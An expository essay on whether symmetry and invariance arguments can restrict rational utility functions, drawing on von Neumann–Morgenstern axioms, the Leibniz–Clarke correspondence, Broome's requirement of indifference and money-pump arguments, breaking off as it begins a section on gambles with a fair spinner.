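# Symmetry and Invariance Arguments for Restricting Utility Functions

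## What a symmetry argument about preferences says

A symmetry argument about preferences starts from a change that seems to make no difference, such as rotating a situation or moving it to another date, and concludes that a rational agent's preferences must not depend on that change. Philosophers and economists have used such arguments to defend views about patience, risk and the equal treatment of persons. Their conclusions are more restrictive than the standard theory of rational choice, which lets an agent want almost anything as long as her preferences are consistent.

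A user of an online forum asked whether a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much an agent wants them, should depend on the agent's angular position relative to the sun when everything else stays the same. The user could find no reason to prefer one direction to another, suspected that the date should not matter either, and wondered whether symmetries in the real world might single out a rationally better purpose for a life. Someone replied that there is nothing obviously wrong with preferring a solar system of one handedness to its mirror image. This reply is the orthodox position in decision theory. The user's reasoning comes from mathematics and physics, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* give the underlying principle as "equivalent problems have equivalent solutions". For example, the solution to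 a mechanics problem for an apparatus that points north also solves the problem for the same apparatus pointing east.

### Preferences, utility and Humeanism

An outcome is what the agent ends up with and may care about. If she prefers outcome x to outcome y, decision theorists write x ≻ y. If she is indifferent between them they write x ∼ y, and x ≿ y means that one or the other holds, so that x is at least as good as y in her eyes. Most choices are gambles, in which the state of the world (the way things turn out to be) settles which outcome an act yields. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

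EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to recover the numbers u(x) from an agent's preferences. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains the method. Take two rewards a and b such that the agent prefers b, and give them utilities 0 and 1. If she is indifferent between a third reward c and a lottery that yields b with probability 1/5 and a otherwise, then c has utility 1/5, because that is the expected utility of the lottery. If she prefers some reward d even to b, and would as soon have b for certain as an even chance of a or d, then d has utility 2. The method works only for an agent whose preferences meet five conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

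- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C, and likewise for indifference.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A with C as the alternative is at least as good as the same chance of B with C as the alternative.
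- Reduction: lotteries that give the same rewards with the same probabilities are equally good, however many stages they have.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of unit and zero, which is also how the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ.

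None of the five conditions depends on what the outcomes are. An agent who cares only about facing north, and gives it utility 1 and every other direction utility 0, satisfies all of them. This permissiveness is the formal counterpart of Humeanism about preferences, the view that a combination of preferences can be irrational because it is inconsistent, but no single preference is irrational because of its content. David Hume wrote in 1740 that a person breaks no rule of reason by preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes the passage as the source of what he calls moderate Humeanism, which adds that a preference may also go wrong by resting on a false belief. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*,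 describes axiomatic decision theory as a formal statement of the same view. Philosophers dispute whether Humeanism is true. A symmetry argument that shows this agent is irrational must rely on either a hidden inconsistency in her preferences or a ground for criticism that Humeans do not accept.

### From beliefs to preferences

The argument is modelled on the principle of indifference, a rule from the theory of belief that gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. Gallow, in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, applies it to an agent's initial degrees of belief, which she should spread uniformly over the possibilities she recognises. On this view, someone who knows only that a die has six faces should give each face a probability of 1/6. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the rule extensively. Later writers called it the principle of insufficient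 reason, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its current name. It leads to well-known paradoxes when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities.

An analogous argument about preferences has four steps. Let g be a transformation, a rule that turns each outcome into another, and let gx be the outcome g produces from x.

1. The outcomes x and gx differ only by the transformation g.
2. That difference gives no reason to prefer either.
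3. Where there is no reason to prefer either of two outcomes, a rational agent is indifferent between them.
4. So x ∼ gx. Since this holds for every transformation in question, utility is constant on each orbit, where the orbit of x is the set of all outcomes that the transformations can reach from x.

Suppose x is eating an apple while facing north, and g is a quarter turn to the right. The orbit of x then consists of eating the apple while facing north, east, south or west. The conclusion is that all four outcomes have the same utility. An agent who ranked one above another would have an arbitrary preference, meaning one based on a difference that gives no reason to prefer either outcome.

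The argument departs from Hume at step three. The philosopher John Broome defended a closely related principle, which he called the requirement of indifference, in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Filipović reports it, an agent may prefer one outcome to another only if some difference between them could justify the preference, and must be indifferent between outcomes that have no such difference. In Broome's second formulation, outcomes with no such difference count as the same outcome. Johan Gustafsson adopts a principle of this second kind in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a study of whether agents who violate the axioms can be exploited. The apple example has four equally good outcomes under Broome's first formulation and only one under the second, but the utility function is the same under both.

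A different worry about step three is that an agent who has no reason to prefer either option might be undecided instead of indifferent. De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, illustrate this with two bets on a coin toss. One pays a euro on heads and costs a euro on tails, and the other does the reverse. If you know that the coin and the toss are symmetrical, you have a positive reason to treat the bets alike, and you would swap either for the other in return for any payment, however small. If you know nothing about the coin, which may have two heads, you have no reason to prefer either bet but also no reason to call them equal, and you need not be willing to swap in both directions. A theory that requires complete preferences doesn't allow for this indecision, so an agent who has no reason to prefer either bet must act as if she were indifferent.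 De Cooman and Miranda conclude that relying on the principle of insufficient reason means mistaking a lack of evidence for evidence of symmetry.

The gap is narrower for outcomes than for bets on an unknown coin. An agent comparing two orientations of an apple has a full description of both outcomes and can see that they differ only in direction. Her case looks more like that of the coin known to be fair. Still, anyone who rejects completeness can accept steps one and two but not step three.

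### Strong and weak invariance

De Cooman and Miranda distinguish two demands that are both called invariance. They draw the distinction for beliefs about gambles, but it also applies to preferences among outcomes of any kind.

Strong invariance: x ∼ gx, for every outcome x and every transformation g in question.

Weak invariance: x ≿ y if and only if gx ≿ gy, for all outcomes x and y and every such g.

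The four-step argument concludes that an agent is strongly invariant, meaning that she is indifferent between each option x and its transformed version gx. A weakly invariant agent may prefer x to gx, but transforming both options in a comparison never changes which she prefers. Economists use both notions. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) defines symmetric preferences by the strong condition. In one of its examples, a consumer will receive some amount in each of several future states of the world. If she regards the states alike beforehand, swapping the amounts between states leaves the bundle equally desirable to her. The same condition applies to a planner who distributes goods among people and regards their names as mere labels.

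Strong invariance implies weak invariance for any agent with transitive preferences. If x ≿ y, then gx ∼ x ≿ y ∼ gy, so gx ≿ gy. Conversely, if gx ≿ gy, then x ∼ gx ≿ gy ∼ y, so x ≿ y.

Weak invariance does not imply strong invariance, and delay is the standard example. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially, so that each day of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. A reward z that arrives after t days then has utility δᵗ·u(z), where u(z) is positive and δ is between 0 and 1. A further delay of s days multiplies the utility of every outcome by δˢ. Because this factor is positive and the same for every outcome, the delay never changes which of two outcomes she prefers, so she is weakly invariant under delay. She is not strongly invariant, since δᵗ⁺ˢ·u(z) is less than δᵗ·u(z) and she would rather have any given reward sooner. For example, suppose δ = 0.9, an apple today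 is worth 10 to her, and a pear today is worth 8. She prefers an apple tomorrow (9) to a pear today (8). If both arrive ten days later, their values fall to about 3.14 and 2.79, and she still prefers the apple. But delaying an apple from today by ten days reduces its value to her from 10 to about 3.49.

Weak invariance is common in decision theory. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (Caradonna and Chambers, 2024) defines an invariance axiom, for any set of options and any collection of transformations of that set, as the requirement that no transformation in the collection reverses or removes a preference. Its examples include constant aversion to risk as wealth changes, the stability of rankings under delay, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. For independence, the options are lotteries, and each transformation mixes a lottery p with some fixed lottery q, turning p into αp +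 (1−α)q for a probability α above zero. The axiom requires that mixing both sides of a comparison with the same q leaves the comparison unchanged. Everyone who accepts expected utility theory therefore already accepts one weak invariance axiom.

Nobody would accept the strong version, on which p is always exactly as good as its mixture with q, because it makes all lotteries equally good. Both p and q would be as good as an even chance of p or q, and therefore as good as each other. The independence axiom is plausible because it is a condition on comparisons, and anyone who uses a symmetry argument to support a stronger condition has to give further reasons for it.

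The weak condition can still settle comparisons that an agent has never made. Caradonna and Chambers imagine someone who prefers an apple in one day to a banana in two, and an apple in two days to a banana in one, but has never compared an apple today with a banana today. If she at least weakly preferred the banana today, weak invariance under delay would make a banana in one day at least as good as an apple in one day, and likewise for two days. This would create a cycle: apple in one day ≻ banana in two ≿ apple in two ≻ banana in one ≿ apple in one. A complete and transitive ranking cannot contain such a cycle, so she must prefer an apple today to a banana today.

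In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) distinguishes invariance from the freedom to choose a unit and a zero for utility, which is easily confused with it. Changing the utility scale assigns new numbers to the same outcomes and does not constrain the agent's preferences. A transformation of outcomes replaces the outcomes themselves. In his example, bread replaces death, cake replaces coal, pie replaces cake and an earthly utopia replaces heaven, with the relative distances between the outcomes preserved. The principle that such replacements never change the ranking of two gambles is a substantive axiom of the weak kind, but it does not imply that bread is as bad as death.

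### Transformations that return to their start

If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and weakly invariant under a transformation that returns after finitely many steps, they are also strongly invariant under it. A transformation g returns after n steps if applying it n times brings every outcome back to itself. A quarter turn returns after four steps, and a mirror reflection or an exchange of two people's positions returns after two.

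The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent prefers x to gx. Weak invariance lets her apply g to both sides, so she also prefers gx to g²x, then g²x to g³x, and so on:

x ≻ gx ≻ g²x ≻ … ≻ gⁿx = x.

By transitivity she prefers x to itself, which is impossible. If she preferred gx to x, the same chain with each preference reversed would lead to the same contradiction. Since her preferences are complete, x ∼ gx.

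Mathematicians know the argument from group theory, the study of collections of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Ordered groups and topology* (2015) uses the same chain to prove that if left multiplication preserves an ordering of a group, then repeating any member other than the identity, which leaves everything alone, never brings everything back to where it started. *Orderable 3-manifold groups* adds Conrad's 1959 theorem that a group has such an ordering exactly when it can act on some ranking without ties so that every member preserves the ranking and every member except the identity moves something. Shifts along a line form such a group, but a group containing a quarter turn has no such ordering.

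Repeating a delay never returns an outcome to its original date, so the chain x ≻ gx ≻ g²x ≻ … never forms a cycle. An exponential discounter can therefore consistently prefer earlier dates, and an agent with δ greater than 1 can consistently prefer to wait. This is why a consistency condition that forces indifference to direction still allows an agent to care about time. Anyone who shares the forum user's suspicion that the date should not matter has to defend strong invariance directly.

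The agent that the proof rules out always prefers to stand a quarter turn to the left of her current position, so her preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a similar case. A dean offers a new professor three contracts that differ in rank and salary. The professor has cyclic preferences among them, pays $20 for each of three successive changes, and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. An agent who foresees the whole series of offers can avoid this loss by refusing some of the trades. Gustafsson therefore describes a version in which the payment comes first. The agent works out that refusing would leave her with an option she likes less than her present one minus the fee, so she pays for what she could have kept for free. The agent who prefers left turns could lose money in the same way, with four trades in each cycle.

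The agent who simply likes north best does not have this problem. She prefers north to east, but a quarter turn of both options changes the comparison to east against south, between which she is indifferent. Her preferences therefore violate weak invariance, which the five axioms allow. Given the finite-order result, a critic has to defend only the claim that rotating both options together should not change a comparison. The rest of the argument follows from consistency, but a Humean can reject that initial claim.

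Extending the argument to rotations through any angle requires the further assumption that the agent's preferences don't jump abruptly between neighbouring angles. This is because some rotations, such as a turn of √2 degrees, never return exactly to the start when repeated, although they come arbitrarily close. Weak invariance under all rotations makes the agent indifferent between any two directions separated by a rational fraction of a full turn. Those fractions lie densely round the circle, so if her preferences have no abrupt jumps, she is indifferent between all directions. Without that assumption, some contrived rankings are weakly invariant under every rotation but still treat some angles as better than others.

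An endless transformation can also force indifference if it leaves something unchanged. De Cooman and Miranda prove that weak and strong invariance coincide for an agent with precise probabilities, even under transformations that never return to their starting point. Suppose a gamble is worth exactly five euros to her. Relabelling the possible results changes the gamble but not a sure payment of five euros. By weak invariance, the relabelled gamble is also worth five euros, so she is indifferent between the two gambles. This argument doesn't work for delay, because delay moves every dated reward to a new date and leaves none unchanged.

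How many preferences the argument rules out depends on the size of the orbits. Suppose an agent receives an apple or a pear while facing north, east, south or west, which makes eight outcomes. There are 545,835 complete and transitive ways to rank them if ties are allowed. Quarter turns sort the outcomes into two orbits, four apples and four pears, and invariance makes the agent indifferent within each. Three rankings survive: the apple is better, the pear is better, or they are equal. Symmetry has no bearing on which of these she should hold. Her utility function originally had eight numbers, two of which only fix the unit and the zero. Invariance leaves two numbers, which we can set at 1 and 0 if she prefers apples. She then ranks every gamble by its chance of an apple, so she prefers a 60 per cent chance of an apple facing west to a 50 per cent chance of one facing north.

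### Which transformations count

The argument so far takes the list of transformations as given. If every permutation of the outcomes counted as a symmetry, an agent could have no strict preferences. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, and let g swap x with y and leave every other outcome fixed. By weak invariance, x ≻ y implies gx ≻ gy, which is y ≻ x, a contradiction. The only complete preference invariant under every permutation is therefore indifference between all outcomes.

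*the 4 logical notions* quotes a more general observation in logic by Alfred Tarski, that only four relations between two individuals are unchanged by every permutation of individuals. They are the relation that always holds, the one that never holds, identity, and difference. If there is more than one outcome, only the relation that always holds can be a complete ranking, and an agent with that ranking is indifferent between all outcomes.

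Requiring too much symmetry causes similar problems for beliefs. De Cooman and Miranda consider an unknown natural number and require strong invariance under all permutations of the numbers. The numbers fall into three classes according to their remainder when divided by three. For each class, some permutation swaps it with its complement, so the two must be equally probable and the class must have probability 1/2. The three classes are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities would add up to 3/2, so no coherent beliefs satisfy the requirement.

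So a symmetry argument needs a separate, non-mathematical account of which transformations count as symmetries. A quarter turn and swapping an apple for a pear both permute the eight outcomes. We treat only the quarter turn as a symmetry because we accept the judgement in step two of the argument, that the taste of a fruit gives a reason for preference and the direction one faces does not.

The account could come from the agent's own concerns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls a proposition neutral for an agent if its truth makes no difference to how much she wants any combination of rewards. For most people, the direction they face while eating an apple is neutral in this sense. Mamou, who defends moderate Humeanism, holds that decision theory assumes a description of the outcomes that already captures what is relevant to the agent, and that the theory can't be used to judge whether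 that description is legitimate. On this reading, the symmetry argument is safe but rules out no one's preferences, because it requires indifference to direction only from people who are already indifferent to it.

The alternative is a standard outside the agent. Broome's standard is goodness, so a fact can justify a preference between two outcomes if it changes how good an outcome is. Filipović doubts that anyone can apply this test without already knowing the answer. He starts with Broome's character Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but who chooses mountaineering over home because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. Cowardice seems a good enough reason to distinguish staying at home after refusing the mountains from staying at home after refusing Rome. Filipović then changes the story so that Maurice would spend the evening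 at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down the real ones. Under Broome's test, silliness justifies the distinction if it changes how good the evening is, but Filipović argues that we cannot settle this before we know whether Maurice may rationally distinguish the two evenings.

The same difficulty arises in the compass example. If an agent feels uneasy whenever she faces south, the two outcomes differ in her mood as well as by a rotation, so step one of the argument fails for her. If her unease counts as a difference, the argument applies only to an agent who prefers north even though nothing in her experience, or in anything else she cares about, changes with the direction.

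## Rotating or shifting the whole world: Leibniz and Clarke

A person who turns to face north changes her position relative to the ground, the sun and other people, and any of those changes might matter to her. If the whole world turned with her, all those relations would stay the same, and the two outcomes would differ only in direction. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Samuel Clarke debated this case in letters in 1715 and 1716. Clarke, an English theologian, defended Isaac Newton's view that space and time are real in their own right. Leibniz held that space is only the order of things that exist at the same time, and that time is the order in which things succeed one another. They were arguing about how God could choose where to put the world, and the same question arises for anyone who ranks whole worlds.

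### The letters of 1716

Leibniz's main premise was the principle of sufficient reason, that nothing happens without a reason why it happens that way and not another. In his second letter in Leibniz and Clarke's *Correspondence* (2000), he illustrated this with a balance with equal weights on both arms, which stays at rest because there is no reason for one side to sink instead of the other. Clarke accepted the principle but added that the reason is often no more than "the mere will of God". In his example, God makes two exactly similar systems of matter and puts them in different places. All places suit matter equally well, so exchanging the systems would have made no difference, and only God's will can explain which went where.

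Leibniz turned this example against Newton in sections 5 to 7 of his third letter, dated February 1716. He assumed Newton's view and derived an absurdity from it:

1. Suppose space is real apart from bodies. Without the bodies, each point of space is exactly like every other.
2. God could then have kept all bodies in the same positions relative to each other but placed the whole the other way round, "by changing east into west".
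3. Since the points of space are all alike, nothing could be a reason for choosing one placement over the other.
4. God did choose one, so something happened without a sufficient reason, which is impossible.

Leibniz concluded that space is not real apart from bodies. He argued the same way about time. If instants existed apart from events, God could have created everything a year sooner, with the same events in the same order, and would have had no reason to prefer one date to the other. Shifting a whole history leaves every interval within it unchanged, so the example does not bear on preferences about when things happen within a life.

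Leibniz's phrase about east and west could describe either a half-turn, which also exchanges north with south, or a mirror reflection, which can exchange east with west alone. Both preserve every distance between bodies, so his argument applies equally well to either, although physicists distinguish between them.

Clarke replied in May that when the options are indifferent in themselves, will alone is a sufficient reason. He added that God would face such choices even on Leibniz's theory that space is nothing but the order of bodies. Three equal particles could be placed in a row as a, b, c or as c, b, a, and God would have no reason to prefer either order.

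Neither man thought that one of the options might be better. Clarke called them "equally and alike good", and Leibniz wrote in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fifth Paper*, his last letter in the exchange, that one time or place "cannot please more than another". They disagreed about whether the two options are distinct, and about whether an agent can choose between two options without a reason to favour one. Leibniz held that the world and its rotated counterpart are the same world, while Clarke held that they are distinct and that God simply picks one. Neither man took up the possibility that an agent might just like one orientation better.

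### One world under two names

Leibniz defended his position with a second principle, the identity of indiscernibles. He wrote in *Mr. Leibnitz's Fourth Paper* that to suppose two things that nothing distinguishes is to suppose "the same thing under two Names". He illustrated this with a story about a gentleman who searched the garden at Herrenhausen for two leaves exactly alike and found none. If Leibniz is right, a utility function cannot give different values to the world and its rotated counterpart, because they are the same outcome. Strong invariance, the requirement that an agent be indifferent between each outcome and its transformed version, then holds trivially.

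Clarke answered in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply* that if God made two drops of water exactly alike, they would still be two drops. A man shut in a ship's cabin cannot tell whether the ship is at rest or sailing smoothly, but the motion is real, and a sudden stop would have real effects. Clarke thought the same of the universe as a whole, and in *Dr. Clarke's Fifth Reply* he added that if the whole world spun, all its parts would tend to fly outwards. These effects come from changes of motion, and a world at rest would behave the same in any orientation, so they support his view of a stationary world only indirectly. He has to establish first that spinning means spinning relative to space itself, and then infer that space has directions in which a stationary world could point.

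In his last letter, Leibniz conceded that two perfectly similar bodies, if they existed, would be two, and claimed only that a wise God would never make them. Grover (1996) argues in *West or Best?* that this concession does not weaken the case against Newton. Leibniz can avoid the problem of the three particles by denying that such particles exist, but nobody can deny that the universe exists, and on Newton's theory God had to place it somewhere. Later physics favors Clarke on the existence of exact duplicates, since all electrons have the same mass, charge and spin. However, quantum statistics count the arrangements before and after two electrons change places as one, which is closer to what Leibniz would have expected.

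Even if the one-world view is correct, it applies only when absolutely everything moves, as Leibniz himself noticed. He wrote that if immaterial beings had existed before matter, their history would distinguish one moment from another, and God could have had a reason to begin the material world at a particular moment. Similarly, a person who turns while the sun stays put changes how things are arranged. Leibniz's argument therefore does not cover the forum user's question about angular position relative to the sun or the agent who likes to face north, and it cannot be used to criticise everyday preferences of that kind.

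### Picking without preferring

Suppose Clarke was right that the two orientations are distinct. Leibniz held that an agent then has no basis for choosing between them, and that when two incompatible things are equally good, God "will produce Neither of them". Clarke thought this confused an agent with a balance, which equal weights leave at rest because it is passive. An agent can move herself, and she may have a very good reason to act even when several ways of acting are equally good. For example, there may be good reasons for two equal cubes of matter to exist, even though one must stand behind the other and it does not matter which.

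Leibniz objected that every action takes some particular form, so a sufficient reason for acting must also be a reason for acting in that form. People may choose an end and then not know which means to choose, but God decides on everything at once. Clarke replied that the choice between the two arrangements does not lack a motive, because God's reasons for making many similar particles are already a motive for putting them in one arrangement or the other. He also complained that Leibniz assumed the principle of sufficient reason when he needed to prove it. *Leibniz on the ‘Justification’ for the Principle of Sufficient Reason* collects Leibniz's answers. One was an inductive argument that nobody had met his frequent challenge to produce a single uncontested case in which the principle fails. This does not answer Clarke, who was offering choices between exactly similar things as such cases,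 because Leibniz could contest them only by appealing to the principle.

Clarke's argument is stronger on this point, at least for ordinary agents. Suppose that creating a world in either orientation is worth 1 and creating nothing is worth 0. Expected utility theory requires an agent to choose an option with the highest value, and if two options tie for highest, she may choose either. An agent who refused to act whenever options tied would get 0 when she could have had 1. Leibniz avoided this result only by maintaining that God never faces such a tie.

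John Broome discusses the human version of the problem in the introduction to *Ethics out of Economics* (1999). The medieval philosopher Jean Buridan described a donkey that stands exactly halfway between two equally good bales of hay and hesitates until it dies. Broome remarks that nobody has ever seen a person do this, because people who are indifferent between two options take one of them. Under a common definition in economics, someone prefers A to B if she would choose A when offered both. This definition counts every pick as a preference and leaves no room for indifference, so Broome says it needs repair.

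A small payment can distinguish picking from preferring. If an agent merely picked the original orientation, offering her a penny to take the rotated one is enough to change her choice. If she turns down the penny and would turn down larger sums, she prefers the original. An agent who only picks gives both orientations the same utility, so her preferences are strongly invariant even though she always ends up with the same one.

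### An agent who cares which way the world points

Grover asks why God could not favour one direction. He criticises Nicholas Rescher's reading of Leibniz, on which the principle of sufficient reason requires only that God have some reason, and a separate Principle of the Best adds that God's reasons concern how good things are. Grover argues that if the two principles are independent, God could adopt a "Principle of the West" and create the world that points west without breaking the principle of sufficient reason. God could even use it only as a tie-breaker, after choosing the best kind of world. God has no reason to choose between the two orientations only if God has already decided to ignore every difference that makes neither world better. Grover concludes that Leibniz must have included this restriction in the principle of sufficient reason from the start, since otherwise the argument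 against Newton fails.

A human agent could have a Principle of the West as well. Let c be the amount she consumes, and let θ be the angle between the way the world points and the way she would most like it to point. Her utility function is

u(c, θ) = c + 0.1·cos θ.

Her favourite orientation adds 0.1 to her utility. Turning the world 60 degrees away from it reduces this bonus to 0.05, a quarter turn reduces it to zero, and a half-turn makes it −0.1. If the world pointed in her least favourite direction, she would give up as much as 0.2 units of consumption to have it turned round. With consumption fixed at 1, a fair coin toss between her best and worst orientations has an expected utility of 1, so she is indifferent between it and a world that certainly points at right angles to her favourite. She would give up as much as 0.1 units of consumption to swap either for her favourite orientation.

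She ranks every gamble by the expected value of a single function, so she satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Nobody can use her as a money pump. The most she would pay to move from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ is 0.1·(cos θ₂ − cos θ₁), where a negative amount means she must be paid, and these amounts add up to zero over any series of turns that ends where it began. Suppose she starts in her worst orientation and pays 0.1 for each of two quarter turns. She will make two more quarter turns back to the start only if someone pays her at least 0.1 for each, so she ends up with at least as much money as she had at first. In contrast, the agent who always prefers to turn left pays for all four turns.

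She does violate weak invariance, the condition that transforming both options in a comparison never changes which is preferred. She prefers consuming 1 in her favourite orientation, which is worth 1.1 to her, to consuming 1.1 in the opposite orientation, which is worth 1.0. After both worlds make a half-turn, their values are 0.9 and 1.2, and her preference reverses. Any agent with complete and transitive preferences who cares about a half-turn also violates weak invariance, because two half-turns return the world to its original orientation.

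The same criticism does not apply to an agent who cares about the date of creation, Leibniz's other example. Suppose her utility is c − 0.001·t, where t is the year the world begins, so that she would give up 0.001 units of consumption to have all of history happen a year sooner. Delaying two worlds equally lowers her utility for both by the same amount, so it never changes which she prefers. Her preferences are therefore weakly invariant, but they look as odd as a preference about orientation. If both agents are making a mistake, a failure of weak invariance cannot explain both mistakes.

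One could also object that the orientation-lover could never check whether she got what she paid for. Every compass and every star turns with the world, so a dishonest seller could take her 0.2 units and do nothing. But people care about many things they will never be able to check, such as whether a promise made to them is kept after their death, and the risk of fraud does not make those preferences irrational.

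She would also struggle to specify the direction she likes. She cannot define it by the stars, because they turn too, so she has to define it relative to the way the world points now. People in a rotated world would use the same words for a different direction. This makes her preference look parochial, but parents similarly prefer their own children while knowing that other parents prefer theirs.

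A Humean's one good criticism of her is that she may be wrong about the facts. If Leibniz was right about space, she is paying to replace an outcome with itself. Hume allowed that a preference can be unreasonable when it rests on a false judgement, so this criticism needs no rule about what people may want. But it is only as strong as Leibniz's theory of space. If Newton was right, her beliefs are true and her preferences are consistent, so a Humean has no grounds to criticise her.

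### Broome's requirement of indifference

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome argues that Humeans cannot stop there. He contrasts moderate Humeans, who object to inconsistent patterns of preference, with extreme Humeans, who object to no pattern at all. The usual example of an inconsistent pattern is a cycle, but Broome points out that anyone can remove a cycle by describing the outcomes more finely.

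If facing west after a left turn and facing west after standing still count as different outcomes, the preferences of the agent who prefers left turns no longer form a cycle. She likes having just turned left, and she pays for it four times, as people pay for rides on a carousel. A critic who calls her irrational has to say either that arriving by a left turn does not make the outcome different, or that she ought to be indifferent to how she arrived.

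These two replies match the two versions of Broome's rule. When no difference between two outcomes could justify a preference, his principle of individuation counts them as one outcome, while his requirement of indifference counts them as two but ranks them equally. If the direction of the whole world cannot justify a preference, both versions rule out the orientation-lover's preference. On the principle of individuation, her favourite world and its opposite are a single outcome because no difference between them could matter to a rational agent. Leibniz also counted them as one, but because he thought there was no difference between them.

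Both rules require a judgement about which differences can justify a preference, and a Humean will object that reason cannot make that judgement. Broome accepts the point and treats it as a reason to give up Humeanism. In a 1996 reply, James Dreier tried to defend the moderate position by asking what the agent herself cares about. Her payments are consistent if she cares about turning left for its own sake, but irrational if she doesn't and merely failed to notice the cycle. This test explains when such payments are irrational without condemning any preference for its content. It also implies that the orientation-lover is rational, because she knows what she wants and is willing to pay for it.

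So the case against her depends on a substantive standard. Broome's standard is goodness, which plays the same role for human agents as the Principle of the Best does for Leibniz's God. In *Ethics out of Economics*, he counts fun as good in itself and lets a person's tastes help settle what is good for her, so kayaking is better than mountain climbing for someone whom it thrills more. A preference about the world's orientation is not a taste of this kind, because rotating the whole world changes no one's experience.

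A difference in experience can't be the whole test, though. A widow may prefer her own wedding ring to a perfect copy even if she would never detect the exchange, and few people would call her irrational. Her ring has a history that connects it to her marriage, whereas the direction of the universe has no connection to anything else in the orientation-lover's life. That seems a fair reason to call the orientation-lover's preference arbitrary, and it depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about.

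### Small improvements

Even someone who agrees that orientation gives no reason for a preference might hesitate to conclude that an agent must be indifferent to it. The small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have both used, is meant to show that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better. Suppose that someone has no preference between a career in law (L) and a career in music (M). Let L⁺ be the same legal career with an extra $1,000 a year, which she prefers to L. If she were indifferent between L and M, transitivity would give

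L⁺ ≻ L ∼ M, and therefore L⁺ ≻ M.

Many people in her position still have no preference between L⁺ and M, so they were not indifferent between L and M. Some philosophers, including Broome, suspect that such comparisons are vague, and others think the person does not know which career is better. On any of these accounts, lacking a preference is not the same as being indifferent.

There are strong reasons for each career, such as security for the law and enjoyment for music, and they are too unlike to cancel out exactly. "No reason to prefer" one career then means that neither set of reasons outweighs the other. The two orientations are different, because if the direction of the world gives no reason at all, there is nothing to weigh on either side.

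We can apply the test to orientation by comparing a world in which consumption is 1 with its rotated counterpart, in which consumption is 1.01. An agent who finds orientation irrelevant will prefer the rotated world, because it contains slightly more of something she wants and differs in no other way that matters to her. If another agent says she still has no preference, orientation must be relevant to her. The extra consumption is a reason to choose the rotated world, and orientation is the only other difference that could stop that reason from deciding her choice.

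The step from "no reason to prefer" to "indifferent" is therefore sound when a difference has no bearing on the choice, but it fails when the agent has reasons on both sides and cannot weigh them precisely. De Cooman and Miranda's bets on an unknown coin are like the careers in this respect, since the agent suspects that one bet may well be better. Leibniz and Clarke could say interchangeably that neither placement has an advantage and that the two are equally good, because both are true in their example.

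### Do the laws of physics help?

Someone who objects to preferring one orientation of the world over another might look to physics for a standard. As far as anyone knows, the laws of nature are the same in every direction. If we rotated the entire world, everything would go on as before, and people would have the same thoughts and live the same lives. This supports the first step of a symmetry argument, that the two outcomes differ only by the transformation. It does not support the claim that this difference gives no reason for a preference, because the laws describe how things move and don't imply anything about what anyone should want.

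The two kinds of symmetry can differ greatly in everyday cases. The laws of mechanics hold equally well whether a house faces the sea or a brick wall, but most people would pay more for the sea view. Turning the house changes its orientation relative to its surroundings, which is what buyers care about.

Mirror reflection tests the connection in the other direction. Until the 1950s most physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physically possible process is also possible. In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had checked this for the weak interaction, the force responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay. Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues then cooled cobalt-60 almost to absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. If the laws were mirror-symmetric, the decaying nuclei would send out as many electrons along the spin as against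 it. In the experiment, more came out against it. A mirror placed parallel to the axis of spin reverses the spin but not the electrons' direction of travel, so it shows them leaving mostly along the spin, which does not happen in nature.

This result probably gave people no reason to stop being indifferent between the solar system and its mirror image, which suggests that symmetry of value doesn't depend on symmetry of physical law. The weak interaction has very little effect on chemistry, so mirror-image people would lead lives almost exactly like ours. Someone who had bet on the number of electrons reaching a detector above the cobalt might win in one world and lose in the other. She would then have a reason to care which world she was in, but that reason would be the money, as it would be with any other bet.

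The experiment affects Leibniz's claim that the two arrangements are one. If God had reflected only the initial arrangement of matter and kept the laws as they are, the later history would not be the mirror image of ours, and the two worlds would be discernible. Leibniz could still say that a history reflected in every detail, including the decays, is the same history as ours, described differently. He would then have to restate the law without mentioning left or right, perhaps as the rule that all such decays have the same handedness.

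## Rotating a fair spinner: symmetry between gambles

The objection to preferring one orientation of the world depends on a judgement about what is worth caring about, but the argument for indifference between gambles on a fair spinner does not. A spinner is a pointer that stops at some point on a circle, and it is fair if it is equally likely to stop in any two arcs of the same length. Suppose an agent knows a spinner is fair. One gamble pays her $100 if the pointer stops in the northern quarter of the circle, and another pays her $100 if it stops in the eastern quarter. Both offer the same prize with the same probability, so she should be indifferent between them.

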